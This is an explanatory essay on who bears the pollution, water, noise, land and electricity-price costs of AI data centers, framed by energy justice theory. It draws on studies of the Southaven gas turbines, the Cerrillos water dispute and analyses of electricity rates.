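# Who should bear the pollution, water, land and electricity costs of building advanced AI

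## What building advanced AI takes from a place, and what energy justice asks

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centers, which are buildings full of computers that use electricity and give off heat. A data center needs land, a power supply and often water, and it can also bring exhaust, noise and new power lines. The companies pay for much of this, but the rest falls on people who live near the site or its power supply (the host community) and on ratepayers, the people who pay a utility for electricity. Energy justice is a field of research that grew out of the American movement against pollution in poor neighborhoods. Its scholars study who gains from an energy system, who loses, and who decides.

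Several of the companies behind the largest data centers hope to build transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term is defined by these effects and doesn't refer to any particular model or building. A data center makes the same noise and draws the same amount of water from the town beside it whether or not its models ever have such effects.

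### From a plot of land to a running data center

The data center owner (the company that will own or operate the building, its computers and any on-site power plant) first looks for a large plot near high-voltage lines, fiber-optic cable and, for many designs, a water supply. It buys the land or an option on it, then applies to the local government for zoning and building permits. Construction turns fields or woods into industrial land.

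Power is often harder to get than land. The owner applies to the utility, whose engineers study whether the local network can carry the load. It may not be able to, even if the state has surplus electricity. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the engineering literature, explains that the capacity at a connection point depends on the limits of the transmission lines, the transformers available and the behavior of nearby equipment. New supply comes slowly. At the end of 2025, about 1,312 gigawatts of generation and 749 gigawatts of storage were waiting to connect to the US transmission system. The utility may therefore have to build a substation, new lines or even a power plant for a single customer. An owner unwilling to wait can install gas turbines on the site, which puts a power station beside the site's neighbors.

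Single projects now approach one gigawatt. Running at full power for a year, a site of that size would use 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours). All US data centers together, for AI and everything else, used about 176 TWh in 2023, an average draw of 20 gigawatts. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, projected in 2024 that the total would reach 325 to 580 TWh by 2028, or 37 to 66 gigawatts on average. Such a wide range matters for fairness because utilities have to choose a level of demand within it and build for that level years ahead, and somebody pays if they guess wrong.

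Inside the building the power goes to racks, the cabinets that hold the processors. One of Nvidia's recent systems draws 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack, so a one-gigawatt site could run roughly four thousand of them. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and cooling equipment has to carry that heat out of the building. Engineers track the overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

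PUE = energy used by the whole facility ÷ energy used by the computers

At a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, cooling and other overhead use 9 to 17 percent of a site's electricity, or 90 to 170 megawatts at a one-gigawatt site. Designers can often lower PUE by evaporating water instead of running electric chillers. This reduces the owner's power bill but puts more demand on the local water supply. PUE doesn't count water, so a site can have a low PUE while drawing heavily on wells in a dry county.

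Data centers run on batteries for the first moments of a power failure, then on backup generators, usually diesel, if it lasts. Neighbors hear and smell the generators when operators test them. Switching to backup can also affect people much farther away. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led many data centers to switch at once, and demand on the grid fell by about 1.5 gigawatts. A similar fault in July 2026 removed more than 3 gigawatts, the largest such event on record, and voltage rose across the region until operators restored it to normal.

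Training also makes a site's electricity demand swing sharply. Thousands of processors work in step and pause together to exchange results, so the site's draw can fall from near full to 20 or 25 percent within seconds. Mughees and colleagues conclude that a poorly coordinated site may force the grid to hold more reserves, reinforce lines or keep fast-responding power plants ready, even when its owner has contracts for enough renewable energy to cover the year's consumption. Those contracts may improve the owner's carbon accounts, but they don't reduce the local grid's costs. Part of this cost depends on how the owner runs the site, because one that stays connected through faults and shifts its flexible work can help the grid absorb wind and solar power.

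| Part of the project | Local costs | Regional costs | Global costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Loss of farmland or habitat, construction traffic | Corridors for new power lines | Emissions from cement and steel, mining for the hardware |
| Grid connection | Substation and lines near homes | Shared spending on plants and lines, risks to reliability | Greenhouse gases from power plants |
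| On-site turbines | Exhaust and noise | Pollution that drifts downwind | Greenhouse gases |
| Cooling | Draw on the town's water, fan noise | Draw on a shared river or aquifer | Emissions from the extra power |
| Backup generators | Exhaust and noise during tests and outages | Sudden swings in demand | Small, while use stays rare |

These are possible costs, and their size varies by site. A cost counts as a burden when a project places it on someone who is not a party to the project. The cost is measured against how that person would have fared without the project.

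### Who pays whom

Customers and investors fund the chain through the AI developer, the company that trains and sells the models. Some developers own their data centers. Others pay rent or computing fees to a separate owner, who pays for land, construction, equipment and power. One company can therefore hold the permits for a site that runs another company's models.

A data center owner that doesn't generate its own electricity buys it from a utility. The utility spends large sums on substations and lines before the new customer draws any power, and recovers them over decades through its rates. If the utility has private shareholders, a state regulator, usually called a public utility commission, decides which spending it may recover, how much profit it may earn on its investments, and how to divide the total between large users and households. Regulators start from cost causation, the rule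 that customers should pay the costs their demand causes. A utility that earns its profit on invested capital has a reason to build. If the data center then closes early or never reaches its forecast size, other ratepayers may have to pay for what the utility built to serve it.

Local government grants the permits and collects property taxes, though it may waive part of them to attract the project. Residents get the services those taxes pay for, construction work, and a smaller number of permanent jobs. A few sell land. Most have no contract with anyone in the chain except as utility customers. A household just across the county line may live with the noise but get no share of the tax revenue and have no vote for the officials who approved the site. The owner has to agree on terms with a land seller and a utility, but it can often build without any agreement with the neighbors.

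### The tenets of energy justice

The environmental justice movement began in the United States in the 1970s, when people protested that waste sites and polluting plants so often stood beside poor communities and communities of color. In the 2000s the political theorist David Schlosberg studied the movement's demands and found that people objected to how pollution was distributed, to being excluded from decisions, and to being treated with disrespect by institutions. *The Concept of Energy Justice Across the Disciplines* (Heffron and McCauley, 2017) reports that an American campaign group has used the phrase "energy justice" since 1999. *Advancing energy justice* (McCauley, Heffron and colleagues, 2013) gave the phrase a scholarly definition by applying Schlosberg's three kinds of complaint to energy systems, from production to consumption, and calling them tenets.

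Distributional justice is fairness in who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Applying it to a data center means comparing the households that breathe turbine exhaust with the people, often far away, who use the models or own shares in the companies that build them.

Procedural justice is fairness in how officials and companies reach decisions and who takes part. McCauley and colleagues call for participation by all groups, impartiality, and full disclosure by government and industry. A council that approved a site before residents could learn how much water and power it would use would fail on disclosure, even if everyone was later better off.

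Recognition justice is fairness in whose interests, losses and knowledge are considered at all. The 2013 article gives the example of British wind power, where regulators, companies and environmental groups often derided local opponents as "not in my backyard" protesters and engaged only superficially with their reasons. A data center owner who labels every complaint about a constant hum "not in my backyard" treats residents the same way.

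Heffron and McCauley added restorative justice, the idea from criminal law of repairing the harm to the victim. They want decision-makers to work out the cost of repair before a project goes ahead, since some projects would then be too expensive to propose. One of their examples is a financial reserve for cleanup. A data center owner might set money aside at the start to remove turbines, fuel tanks and empty halls if the business leaves.

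*Energy justice in the transition to low carbon energy systems* (McCauley, Ramasar and colleagues, 2018) describes cosmopolitan justice, the view that duties of justice extend to every human being in every country. On this view, justice is also owed to people no zoning board will hear, such as those who live beside the mines that supply metal for the hardware, or those whom the site's greenhouse gases harm by warming the climate.

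Another framework is a list of principles from the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues, who began with eight and by 2017 had ten: availability, affordability, due process, good governance, sustainability, equity between generations, equity within a generation, responsibility, resistance to injustice, and intersectionality (attention to how disadvantages such as poverty and race compound each other). The principles come closer than the tenets to standards that a project could pass or fail. *Reconceptualising Energy Justice in light of Normative Uncertainties* (van Uffelen, 2024) notes that Sovacool and colleagues admitted the list does not resolve conflicts between its principles. Data centers readily create such conflicts. For example, a gas plant that keeps power available for everyone in a region also adds to the greenhouse gases that later generations will live with. Most researchers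 have preferred the tenets, which appear in some version in about 61 percent of energy justice studies, compared with 9 percent for the principles.

### Why the tenets need separate moral principles

If a researcher finds that a data center's neighbors breathe more exhaust than anyone else in the county, classifying this as a matter of distributional justice does not establish whether it is unjust. *Problematising energy justice* (Wood, 2023) makes the point with fuel poverty, the condition of people who cannot afford to heat their homes. A libertarian might hold that they have little claim on the money of the better off, while a utilitarian might heat only the homes where warmth adds most to total welfare. Both positions are theories of distributive justice, so using that label does not settle which is right.

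To measure how often scholars skip this step, van Uffelen reviewed 179 articles from 2013 to May 2022 that applied at least two tenets to a case. All but four judged something just or unjust or recommended a policy, but only 57 stated a principle of justice to support their conclusions. Sovacool's list was used in 25 articles, but van Uffelen doubts it is enough, because a reader still needs to know why and when unaffordable energy is an injustice. The gap was widest for distribution, which 112 articles defined without a standard for telling a fair share from an unfair one, while 32 included one. The literature is therefore weakest on how to divide costs, which is the question a dispute over AI's power and water raises.

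Definitions of procedural and recognition justice more often included a standard, such as participation by everyone with a stake. Van Uffelen also criticizes authors who treat such a standard as part of the term's meaning, because people disagree about which standard is right. Some would give residents real power over decisions about a hazardous plant, some would only consult them, and some would leave the decision to experts. An author who builds one of these answers into the definition takes a side without arguing for it.

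Wood also complains that energy scholars treat the tenets separately. In Schlosberg's account, one injustice helps to explain the next, so listing the three kinds separately would miss how they persist. Residents who cannot afford a lawyer or an acoustic engineer have less influence at a permit hearing, officials who already think little of their neighborhood discount what they say, and the next substation goes to the same place.

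Real disputes also fall into more than one category. Dutch residents living above underground gas stores objected to a compensation scheme because it created inequalities between households and because claiming was so cumbersome that it was itself a burden, according to Wood, van Uffelen and colleagues in *Strengthening the foundations of energy justice scholarship*. Their objections concerned repair, shares and procedure. In van Uffelen's study of the conflict, over the stores at Grijpskerk and Norg, the parties disagreed about what restorative justice required, so classifying the conflict as one about restorative justice described it but didn't explain it.

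The critics differ on the remedy. Wood wants scholars to return to the environmental justice movement and to the philosophical debates behind each tenet, and doubts that the field needs one overarching framework. Van Uffelen would keep the tenets as headings with no built-in answers and have authors state five assumptions under them: the principle of justice, whose interests count, the geographical scale, the facts taken as known, and the time period. These assumptions can reverse a judgment about whether a project is fair. For example, a data center may look fair across a county that collects its taxes but unfair in the streets downwind of its turbines. It may also look fair while the owner is paying its bills but unfair over the decades in which other ratepayers finish paying for its power line.

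The tenets are still useful as a checklist. Someone who works through them before approving a site is less likely to overlook the neighbors or the other ratepayers. Energy justice scholars Kirsten Jenkins and Behnam Taebi accept that the framework cannot rank competing demands, but value it for making them visible. Wood and colleagues argue, however, that nobody can deduce from the tenets alone what is unjust or what policy should do about it. An author who claims to have done so has relied on personal ethics, which usually go unstated, so readers cannot examine them.

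AI ethics has begun to use the same terms, after years of attention mainly to bias, privacy and transparency. In *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) apply distributive, procedural and recognition justice to the environmental impact of AI and extend their concern to animals and ecosystems. Some of their figures are dated. They put the training of a large system at about 1.3 gigawatt-hours, a year's electricity for more than 100 American homes, which a one-gigawatt site uses in under an hour and a half. Their moral argument does not depend on this number. They point out that cars also emit greenhouse gases, and that this alone does not make all driving wrong. They therefore look for criteria that separate permissible from impermissible damage, starting with principles from environmental justice.

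For the family beside the gas turbine, such a criterion would have to state what people owe to those they harm while carrying out a project that benefits others. That is a moral principle, and it needs its own argument, whichever tenet the family's complaint falls under.

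## When pollution, water use, noise and land use count as burdens

People who live near data centers complain about exhaust, falling water levels in their wells, lost sleep, and substations built on former fields. Some have suffered serious losses, while others dislike a change that has done them little harm. An effect counts as a burden if it meets three conditions: it leaves someone worse off than a stated baseline, the project causes it, and the person affected is an outsider to the project.

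A farmer who sells a field to a data center owner agrees to give up the land, so losing it is not a burden in this sense. Noise or pollution from the data center is a burden on a neighbor who never agreed to it. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit of an activity that falls on outsiders.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose the night-time sound level in a garden was 38 decibels before a data center opened and is 50 decibels now. The town could have approved a factory on the same plot that would have produced 52, and the legal limit is 55. The garden is much louder than it would be without the data center, slightly quieter than it would be beside the factory, and within the limit. A resident, the data center's owner and a regulator could each use a different one of these comparisons and reach different conclusions about the same noise level.

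Only a comparison with no project shows whether a data center burdens its neighbor. A planning board choosing between a data center and a factory still needs to know how the two compare, and an inspector deciding on a fine needs to know the legal limit.

A power plant can comply with the law and still shorten lives, so legal limits are a poor guide to whether its pollution burdens anyone. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study of the health costs of data centers, notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regards fine particles (PM2.5) as harmful even below the national standard. That standard is a yearly average of 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air, while the World Health Organization recommends a limit of 5.

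In *The AI water issue is fake*, the independent researcher Andy Masley argues that an electric car factory may use just as much water as a data center, and that nobody would treat the factory as a special environmental menace. This is a fair reply to people who think data centers are uniquely harmful, but it doesn't show that the neighbors lose nothing, because a factory would burden them too. The comparison reduces the data center's burden only if the factory would otherwise have been built. If a town turned away a carmaker that was ready to build and accepted a data center instead, its residents would have lived beside a plant in any case, so the data center's burden is the difference between its effects and the factory's.

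### Air pollution from the Southaven turbines

SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, trains its Grok models at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not supply enough power quickly enough, so the company installed portable gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that the company spoke of 27 turbines in January 2026 and that state regulators counted 69 by July. By then their capacity was about 1.8 gigawatts, which rivals the largest power plants in the state. Mississippi classed the turbines as mobile equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. Opponents are contesting that reading of the law in court.

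Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, installed three air monitors at her home. Over four months, fine particles exceeded the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. Her readings are evidence of bad air, but they don't pass the causation test because the area already had poor air and the monitors could not show how much of the pollution came from the turbines.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellite data to track nitrogen dioxide, a gas that forms when fuel burns at high temperature. The satellite instrument TEMPO scans North America every daylight hour and records how much of the gas lies in the column of air above each point. The researchers took the average amount within 5 kilometers of the turbines and subtracted the average for an area 10 to 20 kilometers away, weighted to resemble the site in traffic, land use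 and earlier pollution. They then compared each scan from 2026 with scans from the same hour and calendar day in 2024 and 2025 to remove seasonal effects.

From April to July 2026, the gap between the two areas grew by 1.10 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.66), or about 49 percent of the average column over the site in the two earlier years. In August and September, when the site had more turbines and winds were weaker, the increase was 2.69 × 10¹⁵.

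A change in the weather or in the satellite data might have raised readings everywhere, so the researchers used a second instrument, TROPOMI, to examine 655 other urban locations, where the median change was close to zero. They also scored how unusual each location's change was given its history. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82 in the same months. The highest other score anywhere between 2020 and 2025 was 2.68.

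The pattern around the site suggests that the turbines caused the increase. It grew as the company added turbines, extended downwind, fell by half within about 4 kilometers, and was largest in light winds, which leave exhaust close to its source. Two power plants in the area owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, would have needed to emit about 75 times what they reported to produce the same effect. Construction doesn't explain the increase either, since the researchers found none at Southaven during building work in 2025, before the turbines arrived, or at a large data center site under construction in Louisiana.

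They define the hotspot as the area where the nitrogen dioxide column rose by at least 0.5 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter from April to September. About 116,100 people live there, with a range of 103,000 to 137,800. Roughly two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorized the turbines. About 76 percent are Black and 27 percent live below the poverty line, both higher shares than in either surrounding county. The hotspot contains no official nitrogen dioxide monitor. The two nearest are 25 and 28 kilometers away, and satellite data showed no detectable increase above either, so the official network could not detect the change.

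#### How many deaths, and where

The company publishes no hourly emissions, so Qiang and colleagues used its turbine models, their emission rates and their operating hours to estimate that it emits about 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per hour. They then used a computer model called InMAP to simulate how these gases drift, turn into fine particles and reach people, and estimated that they cause about 4.4 early deaths a year. At the EPA's figure of $11.3 million per death, the damage comes to $49 million a year in 2019 dollars.

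Of these deaths, 35 percent occur in Tennessee, 18 percent in Mississippi, and 47 percent in other states and the District of Columbia. The particles form over hours in the air, and only half of the deaths occur within about 150 kilometers of the site. Most of the deaths therefore fall outside the hotspot that the satellites can detect. Nobody will be able to identify the four people who die, because the model adds up a slightly higher risk of early death for each person who breathes the particles, across a very large population.

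The estimate depends on its assumptions. A second air quality model gives 6.0 deaths, and a more recent estimate of the death risk from fine particles raises the main figure to 8.5. All these numbers leave out greenhouse gases, noise, the particles that the turbines emit directly, the ozone that nitrogen oxides help to form, and the direct effects of breathing nitrogen dioxide, such as childhood asthma. Nitrogen dioxide is most concentrated close to the turbines, so the estimate probably understates the burden most for the people who live nearest.

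#### What pollution controls would cost

Engineers can remove most of this pollution with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Fourteen of the Southaven turbines have SCR. From April to July, the others produced about 78 percent of the fleet's electricity and 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides. Fitting SCR to the rest would cut the modeled deaths by 88 percent. Running the cleanest turbines first would cut them by 20 to 34 percent without new equipment. The same satellite method showed no clear increase at a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, whose turbines have SCR.

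Whether SCR is worth the money depends on how many years of benefits are counted and which people are included. On a new turbine, each dollar spent avoids about 18 cents of health damage over one year, 33 cents over two years, and $1.49 to $1.62 over thirty. Ammonia escaping from the system, at the levels Mississippi allows for a permanent plant on the same site, lowers the thirty-year figure to between $1.20 and $1.47. SCR takes nine to ten years to break even. Temporary authorizations last only one or two years, but the company that leases out the turbines writes them off over 25 years and can move them to other sites. A turbine might therefore spend its whole working life without staying anywhere long enough to justify the equipment. Mississippi also has little reason to require SCR, because the state's own residents would gain less than 30 cents per dollar even over thirty years.

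Retrofitting the turbines already at Southaven would avoid damage worth less than 8 percent of the retrofit's cost during their remaining time there. That may be a good reason to choose a different remedy, but the damage is still a burden on the people downwind, whatever it would cost to prevent.

The Southaven figures also show how much depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Result for the Southaven turbines |
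|---|---|
| The same area in 2024 and 2025 | Nitrogen dioxide column up by about half from April to July 2026 |
| The same amount of electricity from the regional grid | 3.6 times the health damage from nitrogen oxides, but about equal damage once sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles count too |
| The permit for the permanent plant on the site | About five times that plant's yearly limit for nitrogen oxides |
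| The national limit for nitrogen dioxide | No official reading, because the hotspot has no monitor |

Comparing the turbines with grid power favors the company most. Coal plants cause most of the grid's damage from sulfur dioxide and particles, and the people who breathe their exhaust live elsewhere. Even if the total damage is equal, the turbines move some of it to South Memphis and Southaven. The grid also couldn't deliver the power in time, so without the turbines the neighbors would have had no new source of exhaust nearby, at least for some years.

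### Why a modest national average can hide a heavy local load

Han and colleagues used COBRA, an EPA screening model, to estimate that US data centers had a health cost of $6.7 billion in 2023, including the cost of about 430 early deaths. The power plants that supply the data centers accounted for more than nine-tenths of the total, and backup generators accounted for the rest. The total was about 1.3 percent of the harm from all fuel burned in US power plants, factories and buildings. Han and colleagues project a cost of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion for 2028, depending on how fast demand grows.

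In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026), the economist Nicholas Muller used power data for about 2,800 facilities to estimate that data centers caused $24.6 billion in damage in 2025, $20 billion of it from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from local air pollution. The climate share depends heavily on the price assigned to a ton of carbon dioxide. At $50 instead of the default $190, the total drops to $9.9 billion. Muller attributes roughly $3.7 billion of the $24.6 billion to AI, assuming that AI uses 15 percent of data centers' energy.

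Muller's estimate of local pollution is lower than that of Han and colleagues, even though data centers used more electricity in 2025 than in 2023. This is probably partly because Muller uses more recent emissions data and counts only deaths, while Han and colleagues also count illness. *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how power plants respond to the extra demand and attributes 513 deaths from fine particles and 137 from ozone to data centers in 2023. Despite their differences, the studies all estimate hundreds of deaths a year, in a country where air pollution from all sources kills many tens of thousands.

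An average divides the cost among everyone, including people who bear almost none of it. If data centers cause $140 million of damage in a country of 140 million households, the average is one dollar per household, even if all the damage falls on 10,000 households that lose $14,000 each. The real distribution is less extreme but still uneven. Han and colleagues put the average cost in 2023 at about $47 per household. The cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times that average and roughly 200 times the cost in the least-affected county.

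Some of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help power data centers in neighboring Virginia. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the deaths tend to occur away from the data centers, because their location depends on which power plants run and where the wind blows.

COBRA also calculates nothing smaller than a county, so its averages can hide a badly affected street. Both national models assign data centers the average emissions of the power plants in their region and do not model on-site power plants like the one at Southaven. This omission will matter more if companies build what they have proposed. Qiang and colleagues cite a count of 189 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that was in development in mid-2026 to power US data centers directly, nearly double the figure six months earlier. They estimate that each gigawatt of turbines without SCR would cause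 3.4 deaths a year at a place like Southaven.

Greenhouse gases also pass all three tests, because they harm people who have no part in the project. But the damage is spread over the whole world and many decades. It does not depend on where the data center is, so a town beside it has no greater complaint about its carbon dioxide than a town on another continent.

### Water is scarce in particular places

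Critics of AI have often exaggerated its water use, as in the popular claim that a single chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water. The researcher behind that claim no longer accepts it, according to *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), an interview in which Masley estimates that current models use about a thirtieth of a bottle per prompt. At that rate, the average person would need 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise their water footprint by 1 percent. Producing a single burger takes more than 400 gallons of water, according to WIRED (2025). Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's estimate that all US data centers consumed about 0.2 percent of the country's fresh water in 2023.

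Estimates of indirect water use, most of it at power plants, are larger and easier to inflate. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, points out that one influential estimate includes hydropower, which consumes far more water than other sources. Much of that water evaporates from reservoirs. Most of that evaporation would happen no matter who bought the electricity, so that share fails the causation test.

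These arguments are a sound defense of people who use chatbots, but a water manager can't use them to decide whether a town can serve a new data center. In *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research group, Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) agree that the national share is small. They collected records from 65 large facilities around the world and found that withdrawals ranged from 270 to 3.9 million gallons a day, with a median of 121,000. A typical facility consumed 74 percent of the water it withdrew, mostly through evaporation, and returned the rest. They also cite a Bloomberg analysis finding that two-thirds of the US data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress.

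Yearly water use can be misleading even for a single site. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the health paper, found that a data center's highest daily water use is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. The peak comes in the hottest weather, when other people also need more water. A utility has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for that peak, and it cannot borrow water from a distant region because there is no "national reservoir," in the paper's words. In Newton County, Georgia, a company asked for 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up all the spare supply. A representative of the local water authority said it did not have the water.

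The burden therefore depends on more than the number of gallons used. A large data center may burden nobody if the river is full and the owner pays for the new pipes. In one Wisconsin town with less than 2 million gallons a day to spare, a developer's request for 1.2 million led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. A smaller user can do more harm if its demand brings restrictions on watering gardens, lowers a neighbor's well, or uses up capacity that the town needed for housing. A Virginia county recorded that expanding one data center project's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit water for other places and impair their development.

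#### The dispute at Cerrillos

In early 2020 Google received initial approval for a $200 million data center in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, Chile. The region had been in drought for more than a decade. The data center would have used at least 7.6 million liters (about 2 million gallons) of groundwater a day, according to heise's *Potential environmental impact*. That is more than sixteen times the median in the Pacific Institute's data.

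The journalist Karen Hao wrote in a book that a proposed Google data center near Santiago could need more than a thousand times the water that the town's whole population used. WIRED reports that Hao had misread a unit and later acknowledged that the figure was about a thousand times too high. Even with the correction, the data center would have used about as much water as all the town's residents together.

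Residents and the municipality went to court. In February 2022 Google proposed to cool the building with air instead of groundwater, and the municipality and 13 residents then withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits. One resident continued the case. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and asked Google to revise its application to account for climate change, as Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) reported. Google later halted the project.

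The ruling is relevant to the choice of baseline. If the aquifer is already shrinking, the right comparison is the level it would have reached without the data center, not last year's level. Drought and other industries would be responsible for the decline that would have happened anyway, and the data center only for what it added. The added withdrawal would also do more harm each year, because it would come from a smaller reserve. Air cooling would have avoided most of this burden, but it generally needs more electricity, so some of the harm would have shifted to people who live near power plants.

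The site never opened, so nobody in Cerrillos lost water to it, but residents had faced that risk, and a permit hearing has to judge such risks in advance. National totals are of little help there because, as Irina Raicu warns in *When Data Scarcity, Water Scarcity, and Data Center Development Meet*, cumulative numbers can hide a project's effect on a particular community. She adds that companies still don't release figures detailed enough for an informed decision.

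### Noise and changes to the landscape

Cooling fans run day and night, and backup generators add shorter bursts of noise during tests. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports measurements of 40 to 59 decibels in communities near data centers. The EPA's guideline for preventing outdoor annoyance is 55 decibels averaged over day and night, and the World Health Organization recommends no more than 45 at night for road traffic. The measurements and the guidelines use different kinds of averages, so they aren't directly comparable. Long-term noise can disturb sleep and is associated with heart disease, but most evidence about data centers comes from measurements at single sites, and nobody has yet systematically surveyed their neighbors' exposure.

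At Southaven the company built a $7 million sound wall. An acoustics firm reported in March 2026 that low-frequency noise from the turbines could still be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on the distance. Logsdon's children say it keeps them awake. Lost sleep is a clear setback, and the cause is much easier to establish than it was for the particles in Logsdon's air monitors, because the noise is constant and its source is known.

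Land is harder to judge, but there is little evidence that data centers will use up American farmland. In a passage that Willison posted in May 2026, Masley writes that between 2000 and 2024 farmers sold 77 times as much land as data centers will occupy in 2028, and still grew more food than ever. A data center's neighbors therefore can't count harm to the country's food supply among their burdens. But a tenant farmer who loses a rented field when the landlord sells can count that loss, and a household can count changes to its drainage or access road.

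Many residents object mainly to how the place now looks and feels. Such a change can count as a burden when it stops someone from doing something they used to do there, in a way that other people can check. Under this test, a resident who can no longer sit in the garden because of a row of turbines bears a burden, but one who only finds the turbines ugly does not. The test is more workable than counting every disappointed preference, which would let a person who hated the sight of new houses claim a burden and would mean that almost any building wronged somebody. Counting only damage to health and income would be too narrow, because people also build their lives around a place.

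Krystal Polk's family home in Southaven faces the gas plant. Polk's great-great-grandparents bought the land, and Polk's children spent their weekends there, falling asleep to the sound of the trees. Scientific American reports that in 2026 Polk canceled the family's Fourth of July gathering because of the noise and the prospect of pollution. There were already warehouses around the property, so the fair comparison is with a partly industrial neighborhood rather than the countryside of Polk's childhood. Even so, the family has lost the use of its home for a gathering it used to hold there, and that loss counts as a burden even if other people wouldn't mind the change.

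## When a higher electricity bill is an unfair burden

A data center's demand for electricity can raise bills for households a hundred miles away, too far for its noise to reach. Higher bills can be a burden, just as noise and exhaust can, but they aren't necessarily unfair. A family that moves to a town and bids for a house raises prices for other buyers, and few people would say that the family wrongs them. Whether a higher bill is unfair depends on how the data center caused the increase.

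### Two routes to a household bill

When a utility builds substations, lines or power plants for a data center, households pay part of the cost if the state regulator spreads it over all customers.

A data center can raise households' bills through market prices even if no new equipment is built. In much of the United States, utilities buy power on regional wholesale markets. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm E3 that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded and reviewed, describes how these markets work. The market's operator accepts power plants' offers from cheapest to most expensive until supply meets demand, and every accepted plant receives the price of the last one. If a data center's demand brings a more expensive plant into use, all the power sold in that hour costs more, including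 the power that households use. Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay plants to be available at future peaks, and scarcity raises those prices too. The effect of market prices is weaker in states where one utility owns both the plants and the lines, because customers there mostly pay what the plants cost rather than a market price.

Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so it charges an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). A new data center then buys 2 TWh a year. If the utility has plants and lines to spare, serving the data center might add only $100 million of cost, and the average falls to 9.2 cents. If the utility has to build more of them, the data center might add $400 million, and the average rises to 11.7 cents. The average stays the same if the data center adds $200 million, because the new power then costs as much per kWh as the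 old.

In the expensive case, the data center pays $233 million for service that costs $400 million, and the other customers cover the remaining $167 million. A household that uses 10,000 kWh a year pays about $167 more. In the cheap case, the data center pays $183 million for service that costs $100 million, so it contributes $83 million toward equipment that the other customers would otherwise pay for.

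Now suppose the regulator makes the data center pay its own $400 million. The other customers go back to paying 10 cents. But if the utility buys half of their power, 5 TWh, on a regional market, and the new demand raises the market price by one cent, that power costs $50 million more. The other customers' average rises to 10.5 cents, and the household pays $50 more a year, even though the data center has paid the whole cost of its own service.

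| Case | Other customers pay, per kWh | Data center pays, per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 10.0 cents | – |
| It adds $100 million, and everyone pays the average | 9.2 cents | 9.2 cents |
| It adds $400 million, and everyone pays the average | 11.7 cents | 11.7 cents |
| It adds $400 million and pays all of it | 10.0 cents | 20.0 cents |
| The same, but the market price also rises by one cent | 10.5 cents | 20.0 cents |

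The extra $50 million goes to the owners of power plants. Customers of other utilities in the same market also pay more, and their regulators may have no authority over the data center's rates.

### What happened to prices up to 2024

Data center owners look for places with cheap power and a quick connection, so low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, but they still disagree about whether data centers raise or lower electricity prices.

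*Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025), a study by Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle, funded by the US Department of Energy, compares electricity prices across states. It found that from 2019 to 2024, prices fell by more than 1 cent per kWh after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest, and often rose where demand shrank. Utilities were spending mostly on maintenance, so higher sales spread that spending over more kWh, as in the cheap case above. The finding is a correlation, and it covers all growth in demand, not only growth from data centers.

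In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity prices from 2015 to 2024. The study comes from EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund. Data centers need fiber-optic cable, which often follows interstate highways, so the researchers used the length of each state's highways in a 1947 federal plan to predict where data centers would go. They used this length as an instrumental variable, arguing that, once population and economic output are held constant, the plan could affect today's electricity prices only through data centers. They estimated that doubling data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 12.1 percent.

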